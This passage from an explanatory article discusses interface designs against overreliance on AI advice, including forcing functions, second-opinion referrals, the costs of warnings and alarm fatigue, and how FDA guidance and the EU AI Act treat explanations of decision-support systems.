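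People often dislike interfaces that make them think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. An interviewee in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in fields such as healthcare to be more tolerant of such designs, but says that people in routine settings usually abandon them.

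Forcing also can't help if it directs attention to the wrong thing. A doctor who has to study the border for another 30 seconds will still find it ragged. A better prompt would ask the doctor what else in the photograph could have raised the score, ideally with a tool for covering the ruler and rerunning the model.

### Second opinions and predictions without reasons

When a concept is doubtful, the system could refer the case to another person. Xu and colleagues propose automatically requesting a second human opinion whenever the AI's suggestion substantially changes a user's first assessment. This could lead to many referrals. In their experiment, AI support raised physicians' accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, so at least one in five first diagnoses must have changed. Most of those referrals might be for cases where the AI's advice was good. The rule would also miss a faulty concept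 that supports the doctor's own mistake, since the doctor's assessment wouldn't change.

An interface could instead base referrals on the concept's reliability, sending a case to a second expert when, for example, BEARS assigns the concept high uncertainty or the case lies outside the audited population. The second expert would need to judge the case without seeing the AI's explanation, because the same plausible reason could mislead both experts.

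The simplest option is to show the prediction alone. The medical experiments don't settle whether this is better. Physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues gained most from seeing only the prediction, though perhaps by chance. But dermatologists in the eye-tracking study by Chanda and colleagues and radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues did better with explanations.

Leaving out a concept explanation makes most sense when nobody has checked the concepts in it. Users can no longer spot a wrong concept, but they also won't mistake an unchecked one for independent evidence that the label is right. The accuracy of the predictions still has to be measured separately, because hiding the explanation doesn't fix the model.

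### What warnings cost

A warning can lower accuracy if it makes people reject correct advice. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. If a warning makes people follow correct advice 5 percentage points less often, it raises accuracy only if it also makes them override wrong advice over 20 points more often.

This condition is especially hard for an audit record to meet because the record is the same for every case. A box that is always grey can't show which of today's diagnoses is wrong. If its only effect were to make people 10 points less likely to follow any advice, their accuracy would fall by 6 points. To avoid this, the screen could show the label's record next to the concept's, such as "species right in 48 of 59 cases, striped chest right in 29 of 54 when lit". The user could then stop relying on the stripes as a reason without rejecting the species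 label.

Warnings about individual cases can discriminate better, but people stop reacting to them if there are too many, which is known as alarm fatigue. If each of 112 bird concepts triggered a false warning in 5% of photographs, users would see an average of 5.6 false warnings per photograph. With six concepts, about a quarter of photographs would have at least one. The software could warn only about concepts whose correction would change the label, but users would then get no warning about other doubtful concepts, which they may rely on for other purposes.

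### What regulators require

US and European rules treat explanations mainly as a way for professionals to understand and override a system. A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so they don't have to rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. The guidance recommends plain-language information about the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of its validation.

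That information resembles an audit record, but it covers the recommendation rather than each concept. The condition does not require evidence that the explanation reflects how the software reached its recommendation. Software that recommends a drug and cites the relevant guideline could let a doctor judge the recommendation for herself, even if the software reached it in some other way. The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images, so the FDA regulates mole and X-ray classifiers as devices, whatever explanations they give.

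The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy and, where applicable, provide information that helps users explain and interpret the output. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly and override it. Arguably, nobody can correctly interpret "irregular border: 0.9" if the score measures rulers. But the Act doesn't prescribe a test of whether an explanation is faithful.

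These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

For most of the listed uses, the Act also gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. An applicant rejected for the nursing job could ask the employer for this explanation. The employer might in good faith pass on GPT-3.5's remarks about skills, and the Act doesn't specify how to check whether the candidates' gender determined the decision.
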